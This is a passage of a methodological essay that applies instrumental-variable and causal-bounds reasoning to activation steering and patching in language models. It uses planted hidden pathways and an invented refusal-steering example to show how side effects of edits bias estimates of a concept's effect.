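With these labels, Liu and Chen could score methods for detecting hidden pathways. The obvious method is to measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. Their alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), checks what happens later in the model. It repeats the edited run but forces every later MLP neuron, at the final position, into the range it takes on natural prompts with the same answer. Write LD for the log-odds between the two answers after the edit, and LD_clamped for the log-odds in the repeated run. Then

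HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / typical margin

where the typical margin is the median size of LD on unedited prompts. For example, if clamping lowers the log-odds from 4 to 1 and the typical margin is 3, HPC is 1. Activity outside the natural ranges then supplied as much of the decision as a normal prompt supplies in total.

The table covers only successful interventions on Qwen2.5-7B. Each number is an AUC for ranking wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones (0.50 is chance). In the last column, the method first moves the later activity onto a local approximation of natural activity and then clamps it.

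| Task | Pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | HPC | HPC with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | silent | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Pronouns | hijack | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Pronouns | distributed | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Pronouns | in-range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Agreement | silent | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Agreement | hijack | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Agreement | distributed | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
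| Agreement | in-range | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

On pronouns, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances did worse than guessing, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 across all four models, so the wrong-mechanism successes lay closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Neither distance scored above 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, whereas a genuine success often takes a larger one. A developer who discards the edits that move activations furthest might discard mostly good ones.

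HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the first three families in every model. These scores somewhat overstate its performance, because the natural range of a silent unit is exactly zero, so clamping it is nearly the same as flipping the switch. In-range pathways are the more informative test, and on these HPC's scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Projection raised them to between 0.73 and 0.85 on the Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but nothing worked reliably on Qwen's pronoun task.

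Results from a single configuration are also fragile. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes dropped from 246 to 66, and some AUC values changed by up to 0.21. The averages over many configurations are more reliable than any single result.

### What optimisation finds

DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with pathways from the first three families, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task were pathway-dominated. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 17% to 76% in the larger models.

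They also ran a restricted search that excluded the main directions of natural variation and the direction DAS found in the unmodified model. This search should fail if the real signal lies in the excluded part, but on pronouns it still succeeded in roughly 8% to 26% of cases for the same three families, mostly through planted pathways. A high success rate from an optimised edit is therefore poor evidence about the model's normal mechanism.

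In GPT-2, nearly all unrestricted DAS successes on pronouns went mainly through the planted pathways. Adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less useful in the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still went through those pathways.

In unmodified models, Liu and Chen counted the successes with an HPC above 1. For full patches, differences of averages and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task. The restricted search in Pythia-6.9B, with just one main direction of variation excluded, produced 2,232 successes, none of which exceeded the threshold. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of the same search's 154 successes on agreement exceeded it, or about 32%. All 49 came from edits at the final token and involved normally active neurons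 driven outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because an unmodified model has no switch with which to check them.

The low rates are reassuring about pathways like those in the first three families, but not about in-range pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes from the first three families, but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. If 30% of successes in an unmodified model depended on in-range pathways, a test that detected 2.6% of them would flag 0.8% of all successes, the highest rate Liu and Chen saw for standard interventions.

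### A direct effect that researchers can measure

Liu and Chen's design is easy to describe in terms of instrumental variables, although they don't use those terms. The planted pathways do nothing on unedited prompts. When researchers apply an edit with the pathways on and then off, the difference in behaviour is the part of the edit's effect that runs through the pathways. This part is a direct effect γ that they can measure.

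Suppose the developer in the invented refusal experiment plants a pathway after the layer her probe reads, so that it can't affect the first stage of 0.50. Steering raises refusals from 0.30 to 0.60 with the pathway on, but only to 0.48 with it off, so the direct effect through the pathway is 0.12. The ratio of steering's effect on refusals to the first stage is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 with the pathway on and 0.18/0.50 = 0.36 with it off. The gap of 0.24 equals 0.12/0.50, as the formula γ/π predicts.

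Economists can rarely do this. For the draft lottery, they would have to hold the same drawing twice, with and without student deferments, and compare the earnings of the same men.

The measured γ has to be an average over all runs, including those where the pathway pushed towards the wrong answer or changed nothing. The figure of 81% to 100% describes only successes, so it can't be used as γ. The difference also depends on what else pushes towards refusal. If the concept and the pathway would each be enough to cause a refusal, switching off the pathway changes nothing.

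In an unmodified model, the developer could use clamping instead of the switch. The average difference in refusals between the normal and the clamped run would give her a rough figure for a sensitivity analysis, but it could be too high or too low. Later layers may compensate for the clamping, and clamping would miss pathways that stay in range. It may also remove some of the concept's own effect if steering makes the concept stronger than it is on any natural prompt.

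Planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are or how strongly they act. Liu and Chen chose the number of units, their thresholds and their gain, and a search that exploits a strong artificial shortcut might find nothing comparable in an ordinary model. The units also sit only in MLP layers at the final position, so the results provide little evidence about pathways through attention.

What counts as "hidden" also depends on the set of prompts. A unit that is inactive on sentences about kings and keys may be active on other text. Similarly, a computation that never runs on the developer's test prompts but often runs on users' requests is hidden in her experiment, even though it is a natural pathway in deployment.

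### How strong should the edit be?

A stronger edit enlarges the first stage and any ordinary side effects, and it also moves activations further from natural ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering by assuming, without deriving it, that the rest of the network decodes activations less reliably the further an edit pushes them. Braun hypothesizes that the right strength may vary from prompt to prompt. A single strength would then be too weak to move the concept on some prompts and strong enough to break the model on others.

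Whether a weaker edit makes the estimate more accurate depends on how the direct effect grows with steering strength. In an invented example, the true effect of the concept is 0.50, and the first stage rises by 0.10 per unit of steering strength. In the first case, an ordinary side effect adds 0.01 to the refusal rate per unit. In the second, a hidden pathway adds nothing up to a strength of 3, and 0.04 per unit after that.

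| Steering strength | First stage | Ratio with the ordinary side effect | Ratio with the hidden pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Weakening the edit does not reduce the bias from a side effect that grows in proportion to the edit's strength, because γ and π shrink together, but it can eliminate a hidden pathway that opens only above a certain strength. A ratio that stays constant across strengths therefore does not prove exclusion, though one that starts to climb at some strength is a warning that such a pathway may have opened. The climb isn't conclusive, since stronger steering also switches the concept in additional prompts, and the concept may matter more for those.

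Weaker edits give noisier estimates. With 1,000 prompts in each group, the standard error of the ratio in this example would be roughly 0.11 at strength 2 and 0.03 at strength 6. An economist with a fixed number of veterans might have to accept the stronger instrument and its bias, but a developer can generally run more prompts, so she has good reason to prefer weak edits as long as the probe still detects a change.

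Liu and Chen's results suggest that overshooting is a real danger. They took DAS directions trained on unmodified models and applied them at 0.2 to 4 times the normal size. Because of that training, the directions could not have learned to exploit the planted pathways. In the Pythia models, 39% to 63% of the successes on pronouns were still pathway-dominated for the first three families.

Patching has no steering strength, but the distance between the original activation and its replacement plays a similar part. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect of patching one component depends on the state of all the others in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They patched an attention head in GPT-2 small that helps copy the right name into the answer. Inserting the head's normal value into a run on a corrupted prompt raised the log-odds of the right name by 2.58, while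 inserting its corrupted value into a normal run lowered them by only 0.29. The difference between the two effects, −2.28, is an interaction effect.

Such an interaction doesn't by itself violate exclusion, since it can arise from computations the model performs routinely. But a patched run combines one component's value from one prompt with everything else from another, and the result partly reflects how the model handles the mismatch. In the refusal experiment, patching a harmful reading into harmless requests could give a quite different ratio than patching a harmless reading into harmful ones. Patches of single components also don't predict what happens when several change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compares hypotheses about how two attention heads interact. In 171 of 185 cases, the mean squared difference between hypotheses was more than ten times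 as large on joint states as on the states that single-site patching produces.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ change in the component × change in everything else × curvature

Curvature measures how far the later layers' response departs from linear. If the response is linear, the interaction is zero. When the researchers moved a head's activation gradually from one value to the other, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. For small patches, the main effect also grows in proportion to the distance, so only shrinking the patch should leave the interaction at about the same share of the total.

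Using similar prompts shrinks both changes in the formula, so the interaction should fall faster than the main effect. The measurements fit this. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two ways of patching ranked attention heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996). With less similar prompts, the correlation was as low as 0.10. Closely matched prompts need not weaken the first stage, because changing one word can still change a concept completely, as it does for singular and plural.

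## Bounds on the concept's effect when exclusion is doubtful

Weaker edits and closely matched prompts may shrink an edit's direct effect, but neither shows that it is zero. A developer who can't defend exclusion can still report all values of the concept's effect that are consistent with her data and the assumptions she is willing to make. Economists call this partial identification, and the values she reports form the identified set. Bounds on the effect are sharp if nobody could tighten them using the same data and assumptions. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) points out that the bounds describe uncertainty that remains even when researchers know the distribution of the observed variables exactly. A confidence interval, by contrast, shrinks as the sample grows.

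No published study seems to have computed such bounds for an edited language model. The invented refusal experiment includes every number needed to apply the standard formulas, if we treat the probe's reading as the concept's value.

### The worst case

The ratio of 0.60 applies only to runs that steering switched. To predict what the unedited model does, the developer needs to know how much higher the refusal rate would be, with steering off, if the model represented every request as harmful than if it represented every request as harmless. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski showed how to bound an average effect like this without assuming anything about why some cases receive the treatment and others don't.

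With steering off, 20% of runs read as harmful, and 16% of all runs both read as harmful and end in refusal. Nobody can observe how the other 80% would have ended if the model had represented those requests as harmful. The refusal rate with every request represented as harmful is therefore between 0.16, if none of them would have ended in refusal, and 0.96, if all of them would have. By the same reasoning, the refusal rate with every request represented as harmless is between 0.14 and 0.34. The concept's average effect is the difference between the two rates, so it lies between 0.16 − 0.34 = −0.18 and 0.96 − 0.14 = 0.82. With steering on, it lies between 0.53 − 0.77 = −0.24 and 0.83 − 0.07 = 0.76.

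Both intervals have a width of exactly one. If a share q of runs reads as harmful, the first refusal rate is uncertain by 1 − q and the second by q, which add up to one. The interval also always contains zero, because no table of this kind can rule out that every run would have ended the same way under the other reading. *Nonparametric Bounds for Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Treatment Rules* (2025) makes the same observation about yes-or-no treatments in medicine. More prompts wouldn't narrow the intervals. The coin toss doesn't narrow them either, because without exclusion the steered runs provide no information about how the model behaves unsteered.

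### What a valid instrument adds

If exclusion holds, the refusal rate with every request represented as harmful is the same whether steering is on or off, so it must lie in both intervals. The same goes for the rate with every request represented as harmless.

| Refusal rate if the model represented every request as | Steering off | Steering on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.16 to 0.96 | 0.53 to 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.83 |
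| Harmless | 0.14 to 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.14 to 0.34 |

The average effect therefore lies between 0.53 − 0.34 = 0.19 and 0.83 − 0.14 = 0.69. With 2,000 runs in each condition, the standard error of the lower limit would be only about 0.015. The developer can conclude that the concept raises refusals on average without assuming monotonicity or the same effect in every run.

A valid instrument doesn't always determine the sign of the average effect. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical clinical trial in which random assignment raises the share of treated patients from 30% to 70%. The average effect of treatment could still be anything from −0.118 to 0.482.

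In both examples the width is one minus the first stage. All of the uncertainty comes from the runs that steering didn't switch. If no run moves the wrong way, there are three groups:

- The 50% of runs that switch contribute 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 to the average effect.
- The 20% that read as harmful either way end in refusal 80% of the time. Nobody knows how often they would if they read as harmless, so they contribute between −0.04 and 0.16.
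- The 30% that read as harmless either way end in refusal 23% of the time, and contribute between −0.07 and 0.23.

The sum again runs from 0.19 to 0.69, so assuming monotonicity doesn't narrow the interval. Running every prompt in both conditions doesn't narrow it either, because half of the prompts would still show only one reading. An edit that switched more runs would narrow it, but would probably have to be stronger and have more side effects. A weak edit is reasonable for estimating the effect in the runs that switch, but it gives wide bounds on the average over all runs.

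The developer could also assume a limit on the confounding. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen do this with a parameter Λ. Within each arm of the trial, knowing how a patient would fare under a given treatment may multiply or divide the odds that the patient receives it by at most Λ. With Λ = 1.6, their interval shrinks to [0.131, 0.293], and it includes zero only once Λ reaches 3.2. Values of Λ below 1.375 contradict the data. In the refusal experiment, the confounders are features of the prompt, such as the word "explosive", and the developer can at least measure how strongly the obvious ones predict both the reading and the refusal.

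### Balke and Pearl's bounds

Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl found sharp bounds in 1997 by listing every way a run could respond. A run may read as harmful always, never, only with steering, or only without it. It may end in refusal always, never, only if it reads as harmful, or only if it reads as harmless. Combining these responses gives 16 types of run. The share of runs in each type is unknown, but each of the eight shares in the developer's table is a sum of some of these unknown shares. Linear programming, a standard way to maximise or minimise a sum under linear constraints, then gives the largest and smallest average effects that fit the table. In *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, Bellot (2026) works out which causal diagrams allow sharp bounds to be found with a single linear program, and the basic instrument design is one of them.

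Balke and Pearl assume that steering has no direct effect in any single run, which is stronger than Manski's assumption that it leaves the average refusal rate unchanged at each concept value. Balke and Pearl's bounds can therefore be tighter, but only when the table implies that some runs moved the wrong way. Otherwise the three-group calculation applies and gives Manski's bounds. The invented table is consistent with no run moving the wrong way, so Balke and Pearl's formulas also give 0.19 to 0.69.

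### Allowing a small direct effect

Suppose the developer thinks that steering has some direct effect but not a large one. She assumes that, if the concept value were held fixed at either harmful or harmless, steering would change the average refusal rate by at most δ. The steered runs put the refusal rate for "harmful" between 0.53 and 0.83, so the unsteered rate must lie between 0.53 − δ and 0.83 + δ. The unsteered runs alone already put the rate for "harmless" between 0.14 and 0.34, and a small δ doesn't change that. The average effect in unsteered operation is then between

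(0.53 − δ) − 0.34 = 0.19 − δ

and

(0.83 + δ) − 0.14 = 0.69 + δ

The effect is certainly positive if δ is below 0.19, the tipping value. As δ increases, the upper limit rises until it reaches 0.82 at δ = 0.13, and the lower limit falls until it reaches −0.18 at δ = 0.37. The unsteered runs rule out effects beyond those limits. If steering's direct effect were at most 0.12 at either concept value, the size of the planted pathway's direct effect in an earlier invented example, the interval would be 0.07 to 0.81.

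These bounds are sharp. For the lower limit, take δ = 0.19 and suppose that, with steering off, the 20% of runs that read as harmful would all end in refusal if they read as harmless. The refusal rate for "harmless" is then 0.14 + 0.20 = 0.34. Suppose also that 18% of all runs read as harmless but would end in refusal if they read as harmful. The rate for "harmful" is then 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.34, so the concept has no average effect. With steering on, let the rate be 0.53 for "harmful" and still 0.34 for "harmless". Steering then shifts the "harmful" rate by exactly 0.19, and every share in the table is unchanged.

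Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity*, prove the general result. They study several ways to relax the assumptions about an instrument gradually, from full validity to no restriction, including the limit δ. They allow the treatment's effect to differ from case to case and don't assume monotonicity. The treatment and the instrument must take a limited number of values, but the outcome can be continuous. Their application uses weather as an instrument to test whether a large audience on a film's opening weekend attracts more viewers later. The effect is positive if the instrument is valid, but fairly small relaxations make its sign uncertain.

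The analysis also gives the smallest relaxation, δ, that reconciles the assumptions with the data. Suppose 36% of steered runs had read as harmless and ended in refusal. Under exclusion, the refusal rate for "harmless" would have to be at least 0.36, but the unsteered runs limit it to at most 0.34. The data would then refute exclusion, and δ would have to be at least 0.02. The actual table is consistent with δ = 0, which is weak evidence for exclusion because the intervals are wide and overlap easily.

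If the concept had the same effect in every run, a direct effect would have to reach 0.30 to reduce the estimate to zero. The tipping value of 0.19 is lower because it also allows for the worst possible behaviour in runs that steering never switched. Reporting either number would meet Lin and Liu's demand that authors explain how a conclusion changes if an assumption fails.

### Limiting how many runs have a direct effect

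An average limit such as δ allows large direct effects that cancel out, with steering causing refusals in some runs and preventing them in others. Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, instead limits the share of cases in which the instrument has any direct effect. Call this share θ. Duarte keeps monotonicity and random assignment, and derives sharp bounds on the effect among compliers, here the runs that steering switches. Applied to the invented data, the lower bound is

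(reduced form − θ) / first stage = (0.30 − θ) / 0.50

and the upper bound is (0.30 + θ) / 0.50, up to a maximum of 1. If steering has a direct effect in at most 5% of runs, the concept's effect lies between 0.50 and 0.70. The sign becomes uncertain when θ reaches 0.30. At that point, 30% of runs may simply end in refusal whenever steering is on, whatever the model represents, and the concept may do nothing in the runs that switch.

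A direct effect in 19% of runs is enough to make the sign of the average effect over all runs uncertain, because the concept's effect may be negative in runs that steering didn't switch. So a developer who reports how robust her result is has to say which effect she means.

Duarte re-examines a study of whether voting is habit-forming, based on 221,642 observations. Researchers had randomly sent people letters urging them to vote in a primary, and the strongest version said that neighbours would learn whether the recipient had voted. Under the usual assumptions, voting in the primary raised turnout in a later election by 12.8 percentage points among people who voted because of the letter. But people may have voted later because they remembered the letter. If this happened to only 1.06% of them, the habit effect could be zero. The letters raised later turnout by only about one percentage point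 overall, so a few direct effects could account for the whole difference. Steering often changes behaviour much more than that, so the sign of the estimated effect is harder to overturn, although steering's direct effects may also be far more common.

The paired test of exclusion described earlier gives a minimum for θ, namely the share of runs in which the answer changes but the reading doesn't. θ may be higher, because a direct effect in a run that switches looks like an effect of the concept.

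Duarte's formulas also cover runs that steering moves in the wrong direction, as long as exclusion holds. In the invented data, the effect among runs that steering switches to harmful is at least 0.46, no matter how many others it switches to harmless. Unlike a failure of exclusion, a failure of monotonicity alone can't reverse the effect's sign here.

### Knowing only the direction

Sometimes a developer doesn't know how large the side effects are but knows whether they raise or lower refusals. For example, a steering vector that overlaps with the refusal direction probably adds refusals. If the direct effect can only raise refusals and the concept has the same effect in every run, the reduced form is too large and the ratio of 0.60 is an upper limit on the concept's effect.

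Clarke and Matta (2018), in *Practical considerations for questionable IVs*, trace this idea to Manski and John Pepper, who replaced the requirement of no direct effect with an inequality. The inequality also works without a constant effect. For unsteered operation, the invented data give these intervals:

| Assumed direct effect of steering at a fixed concept value | Average effect of the concept |
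|---|---|
| None | 0.19 to 0.69 |
| At most 0.10 in either direction | 0.09 to 0.79 |
| Only raises refusals, by any amount | −0.18 to 0.69 |
| Only lowers refusals, by any amount | 0.19 to 0.82 |
| Any direction, any amount | −0.18 to 0.82 |

If side effects can only lower refusals, the lower limit stays at 0.19 however large they are, whereas if they can only raise refusals, the lower limit is no better than with no assumption, and the claim that the concept matters loses its support. A developer who mainly wants to show that a concept has some effect should therefore look for edits whose side effects oppose the predicted change. Garbled text is one such side effect if she counts it as no refusal, although the same vector may also promote stock refusal phrases, which would raise refusals.

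### Nevo and Rosen's comparison

Aviv Nevo and Adam Rosen proposed bounds for instruments that are flawed but less flawed than the treatment itself. Clarke and Matta, who wrote software for the method, set out its two main assumptions. Let ε stand for everything that influences refusal apart from the concept, including any direct effect of steering, and let ρ stand for a correlation. The first assumption is that the instrument and the treatment are correlated with ε in the same direction:

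ρ(X, ε) × ρ(Z, ε) ≥ 0

The second is that the instrument's correlation is no stronger:

|ρ(Z, ε)| ≤ |ρ(X, ε)|

Suppose both correlations are positive in the refusal experiment. Dangerous wording makes both a harmful reading and a refusal more likely, and steering directly adds some refusals. A simple comparison of harmful and harmless readings across all runs gives an effect of 0.58, and the instrument gives 0.60. Both estimates are then too high, so the true effect is at most 0.58. The second assumption tightens this further. If Z and X were equally correlated with ε, the combination

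V = σ_X × Z − σ_Z × X

where σ is a standard deviation, would be uncorrelated with ε and would be a valid instrument. Using V in place of Z gives 0.55, which becomes the new upper limit when Z is less correlated with ε than X is.

Neither assumption gives a lower limit, so neither rules out the possibility that the concept has no effect. Clarke and Matta explain that a single instrument gives two-sided bounds only if it is negatively correlated with the treatment, in which case the two estimates err in opposite directions. For steering towards harmfulness, this would mean that side effects lower refusals while prompt wording raises them. The true effect would then have to be at least 0.60 and at most 0.58, which is impossible. The invented data are therefore inconsistent with this combination of assumptions if the effect is constant.

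The second assumption is also hard to justify for steering. The developer flips a coin to decide which runs to steer, so Z is correlated with ε only through steering's direct effect. X is correlated with ε mainly through the wording of the prompts. There is no general reason for a steering vector's side effects to be smaller than the confounding in a particular set of prompts. If the developer balances her prompts so that harmful and harmless requests use similar words, she reduces the confounding but not the side effects. Better experimental design therefore makes the assumption less plausible. To justify it, she would need separate evidence on the size of the direct effect, which she could use to set δ directly.

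### Concepts with more than two values

Many concepts come in degrees, and the worst-case bounds quickly become useless for them. To bound the refusal rate at one level of harmfulness, the developer can use only the runs measured at that level. If two levels make up shares p and q of the runs, the interval for the difference between their refusal rates is 2 − p − q wide. With only two levels, p + q = 1 and the width is 1. With five equally common levels, the width is 1.6 out of a possible 2. On a continuous scale, each exact value has probability zero, so the interval runs from −1 to 1.

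A valid instrument helps only if it moves many runs to the level in question. Directional patching can do this better than steering because it overwrites the reading in every run. But forcing very different prompts to the same value requires large changes to some activations, which increases the risk of hidden pathways.

Worst-case bounds also require knowing the lowest and highest values the outcome can take. These are known for a refusal rate, but interpretability researchers often measure log-odds, which have no limits, so the worst-case interval is infinite. Sharp bounds are still practical to compute for graded outcomes, such as a refusal score from 1 to 5. Boushehrian, Badri and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds*, prove that the number of terms in the sharp formula grows exponentially with the number of outcome values, but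 their software computes them all in milliseconds when the instrument is binary. They also note that with continuous variables and no further restrictions, no data could refute the instrument's assumptions. Dorn and Yap (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators*, measure violations by how much one would have to reweight the observed outcomes, which doesn't depend on the outcome's scale. However, their bounds are wider than necessary for failures of exclusion.

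Concepts with several components are harder still to bound. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and most will be too rare to give an informative interval. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* finds a similar problem in experiments that patch one component at a time. It considers a class of possible interactions between components, described by polynomials up to the third degree, and assumes that each component responds linearly to the ones before it. Under these conditions, single-component patching misses 30% of the dimensions of this class with two components and 71.4% with five. Combining many features into a single harmfulness score avoids the shortage of data, but the score may mix components with different effects, as total cholesterol does.

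With a continuous score, the developer therefore has to assume something about the shape of the relation between the concept and refusal. The usual assumption is that the relation is linear, so each additional unit of represented harmfulness changes the refusal rate by the same amount. Assuming instead that a higher score never makes refusal less likely would build in the sign she wants to establish.

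## Varying and estimating the direct effect

Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, assume that the relation is linear and then treat the direct effect as a number that the researcher can vary. Their model has the same two equations as the draft lottery example:

Y = Xβ + Zγ + ε

X = Zπ + V

As before, the reduced form is βπ + γ, and the data can't show how much of it is γ. For any assumed γ, however, the concept's effect follows:

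β(γ) = (reduced form − γ) / π

With the invented numbers, this is (0.30 − γ)/0.50. If steering directly raises the refusal rate by 0.10, the concept's effect is 0.40 instead of 0.60. The effect reaches zero when γ is 0.30, so the tipping value equals the reduced form. *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (Taylor and Wulff, 2026) points out that this holds for any linear analysis with a single instrument, so the reduced form already shows everything the analysis can show about the sign. The analysis still helps the developer, because she can compare 0.30 with side effects she has measured in the same units.

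The nonparametric bounds gave a lower tipping value, 0.19, because they allow the concept to lower refusals in runs that steering never switched. The linear model rules this out by giving every run the same β. Without that assumption, the formula still gives the concept's average effect in the runs that steering switches, provided that steering switches no run in the wrong direction and γ is the average direct effect over all runs. With a γ of 0.20, for example, the concept would raise refusals by 0.20 on average in the runs that switch, but its average effect over all runs could be zero.

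### A weak first stage

Suppose a second experiment uses a gentler edit that switches only 10% of runs and raises the refusal rate by 0.06. Its ratio is also 0.60, but it is much more sensitive to a direct effect.

| Direct effect γ | Concept's effect, first stage 0.50 | Concept's effect, first stage 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
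| 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

Each percentage point of direct effect lowers the estimate by 0.02 in the first experiment and by 0.10 in the second. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld cite simulations by Small and Rosenbaum suggesting that a strong instrument with a slight bias may be better than a weak one with less bias.

Running more prompts doesn't solve this problem. In *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables*, Cinelli and Hazlett distinguish it from the statistical problem of weak instruments, which depends on sample size. With 2,000 runs in each condition, a first stage of 0.10 would be more than seven standard errors from zero, but a direct effect of 0.05 would still cut the estimate from 0.60 to 0.10.

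### Turning beliefs about γ into an interval

A developer rarely knows γ exactly, but she may be able to defend a range. Conley and colleagues compute an ordinary confidence interval for each γ in the range and report the union of these intervals. With 2,000 independent runs in each condition, the ratio in the running example has a standard error of about 0.026. If γ is 0, the 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.65, and if γ is 0.10, it runs from 0.35 to 0.45. The union over all values of γ from 0 to 0.10 runs from 0.35 to 0.65. Two thirds of that width comes from not knowing γ, and running more prompts would not reduce it.

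In large samples, the union contains the true effect at least 95% of the time if the true γ is in the assumed range and the model is correct. In simulations with an assumed range of −0.3 to 0.3, Taylor and Wulff found that the union always contained the true effect when γ was 0 or 0.2 and never did when γ was 0.5.

The union is also slightly wider than it needs to be, because the direct effect can't bias the estimate upward and downward at the same time. *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models* (2018) takes one estimate and multiplies its standard error by a larger critical value that allows for the worst possible bias. If the developer centres her estimate on γ = 0.05, this gives an interval of about 0.36 to 0.64. The improvement is small here because the sampling error is small compared with the range for γ.

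A range treats all its values alike, but the developer may think some are more likely than others. She can express this as a prior distribution, a statement of how probable each value of γ is before she sees the results. If the prior is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

centre = ratio − μ/π

variance = (standard error of the ratio)² + (σ/π)²

A prior on γ with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03 gives an interval from 0.37 to 0.63, centred at 0.50. This interval has a weaker guarantee than the union. It contains the true effect 95% of the time on average over values of γ drawn from the prior, but may do so less often for the particular γ of her steering vector.

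The formula comes from an approximation in which γ shrinks along with the sampling error as the sample grows, but running more prompts doesn't reduce the side effects of steering. Taylor and Wulff show that the average guarantee can also hold for a prior of fixed width if the prior is correct and further conditions are met.

A full Bayesian analysis also places priors on the other unknowns, including β, and updates them all together. The data can't separate β from γ, so the result for γ mostly reflects the priors. The data can still rule out some combinations of the two. For example, no effect on a refusal rate can be larger than 1 in either direction, so in the running example γ must lie between −0.20 and 0.80. According to van Kippersluis and Rietveld, Conley and colleagues found that the Bayesian results were very similar to those from the simpler normal formula. The developer should probably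 spend her effort justifying μ and σ rather than choosing between these methods.

Because of sampling error, she also has a second tipping value, where the 95% interval first includes zero. The estimate changes sign at γ = 0.30, but the interval includes zero from about 0.27, or from about 0.17 with only 100 runs in each condition. Taylor and Wulff report both values for each of the three studies they re-examine, and the two can be far apart. In a study of whether strong family clans in China reduce bank borrowing, a direct effect about 15% as large as the reduced form removes statistical significance, but the sign reverses only when the direct effect is as large as the reduced form. A developer whose two values are that far apart should run more prompts before she worries about side effects.

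### When the first stage is barely measurable

The intervals above rely on a normal approximation for the ratio, which is unreliable when the first stage is small compared with its sampling error. The 1949 Anderson–Rubin test avoids dividing by the first stage. For each candidate effect b, the researcher subtracts bX from the outcome and tests whether the instrument still predicts the remainder, which it should not if b is the true effect and exclusion holds. The confidence set contains every b that the test does not reject.

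Lee (2026), in *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test*, extends the test to instruments with a direct effect. A candidate b now stays in the set if at least one permitted value of γ reconciles it with the data. If γ can be anything from −g to g, and sampling error is negligible, the set is

ratio ± g/|π|

Sampling error widens it in smaller samples. If the errors are normal with constant variance, the test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a candidate that is compatible with the permitted range, however weak the first stage is.

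Lee first applies the test to retirement saving, using eligibility for a workplace 401(k) plan as an instrument for joining one. Eligibility strongly predicts participation, with a first-stage F statistic (a measure of the instrument's strength relative to sampling noise) of 12,484. The new sets are almost identical to ordinary unions of intervals. The estimated effect on savings is about $13,200, and the 95% set includes zero once the permitted direct effect reaches $6,700.

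The second application estimates the return to an extra year of schooling, using quarter of birth as the instrument. Compulsory-schooling laws allow children born at different times of the year to leave school with different amounts of education. A version with 30 instruments has an F of only 4.9. Even assuming no direct effect, the new 95% set runs from 1.4% to 17.9% higher earnings per year of schooling, in log points, while the ordinary interval runs from 5.8% to 12.1%. Researchers who used the ordinary interval would therefore have understated their uncertainty by more than half.

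If the gentle edit raises the share of harmful readings from 0.20 to 0.30, then with 100 runs in each condition F is about 2.7, and Lee's set contains arbitrarily large effects in both directions. The experiment is then uninformative about the concept, whatever the developer believes about γ. With 2,000 runs in each condition, F is about 54, and the choice of test should matter little. Developers can usually run that many prompts, so they need this test mainly when each run is expensive, as with long agent tasks.

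### Refusal as a yes-or-no outcome

In the linear model, a direct effect adds the same number of percentage points whatever the starting refusal rate, which is implausible near 0% or 100%. A probit model instead assumes that each run has a hidden score, made up of the measured causes and normally distributed noise, and that the language model refuses when the score exceeds zero. The same change in the score then changes the refusal rate most when that rate is near 50%. Taylor and Wulff adapt Conley and colleagues' method to the probit model.

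"Steering and Erasure as Imperfect Instruments" warns that a direct effect stated on the hidden scale is easy to get wrong, because two versions of the scale are in common use. The ratio between them depends on the correlation between the unmeasured influences on the treatment and those on the outcome. When that correlation was 0.8, confusing the two scales lowered the coverage of nominal 95% intervals to about 76%. The paper recommends stating γ in percentage points of the outcome, which a developer can measure by counting refusals.

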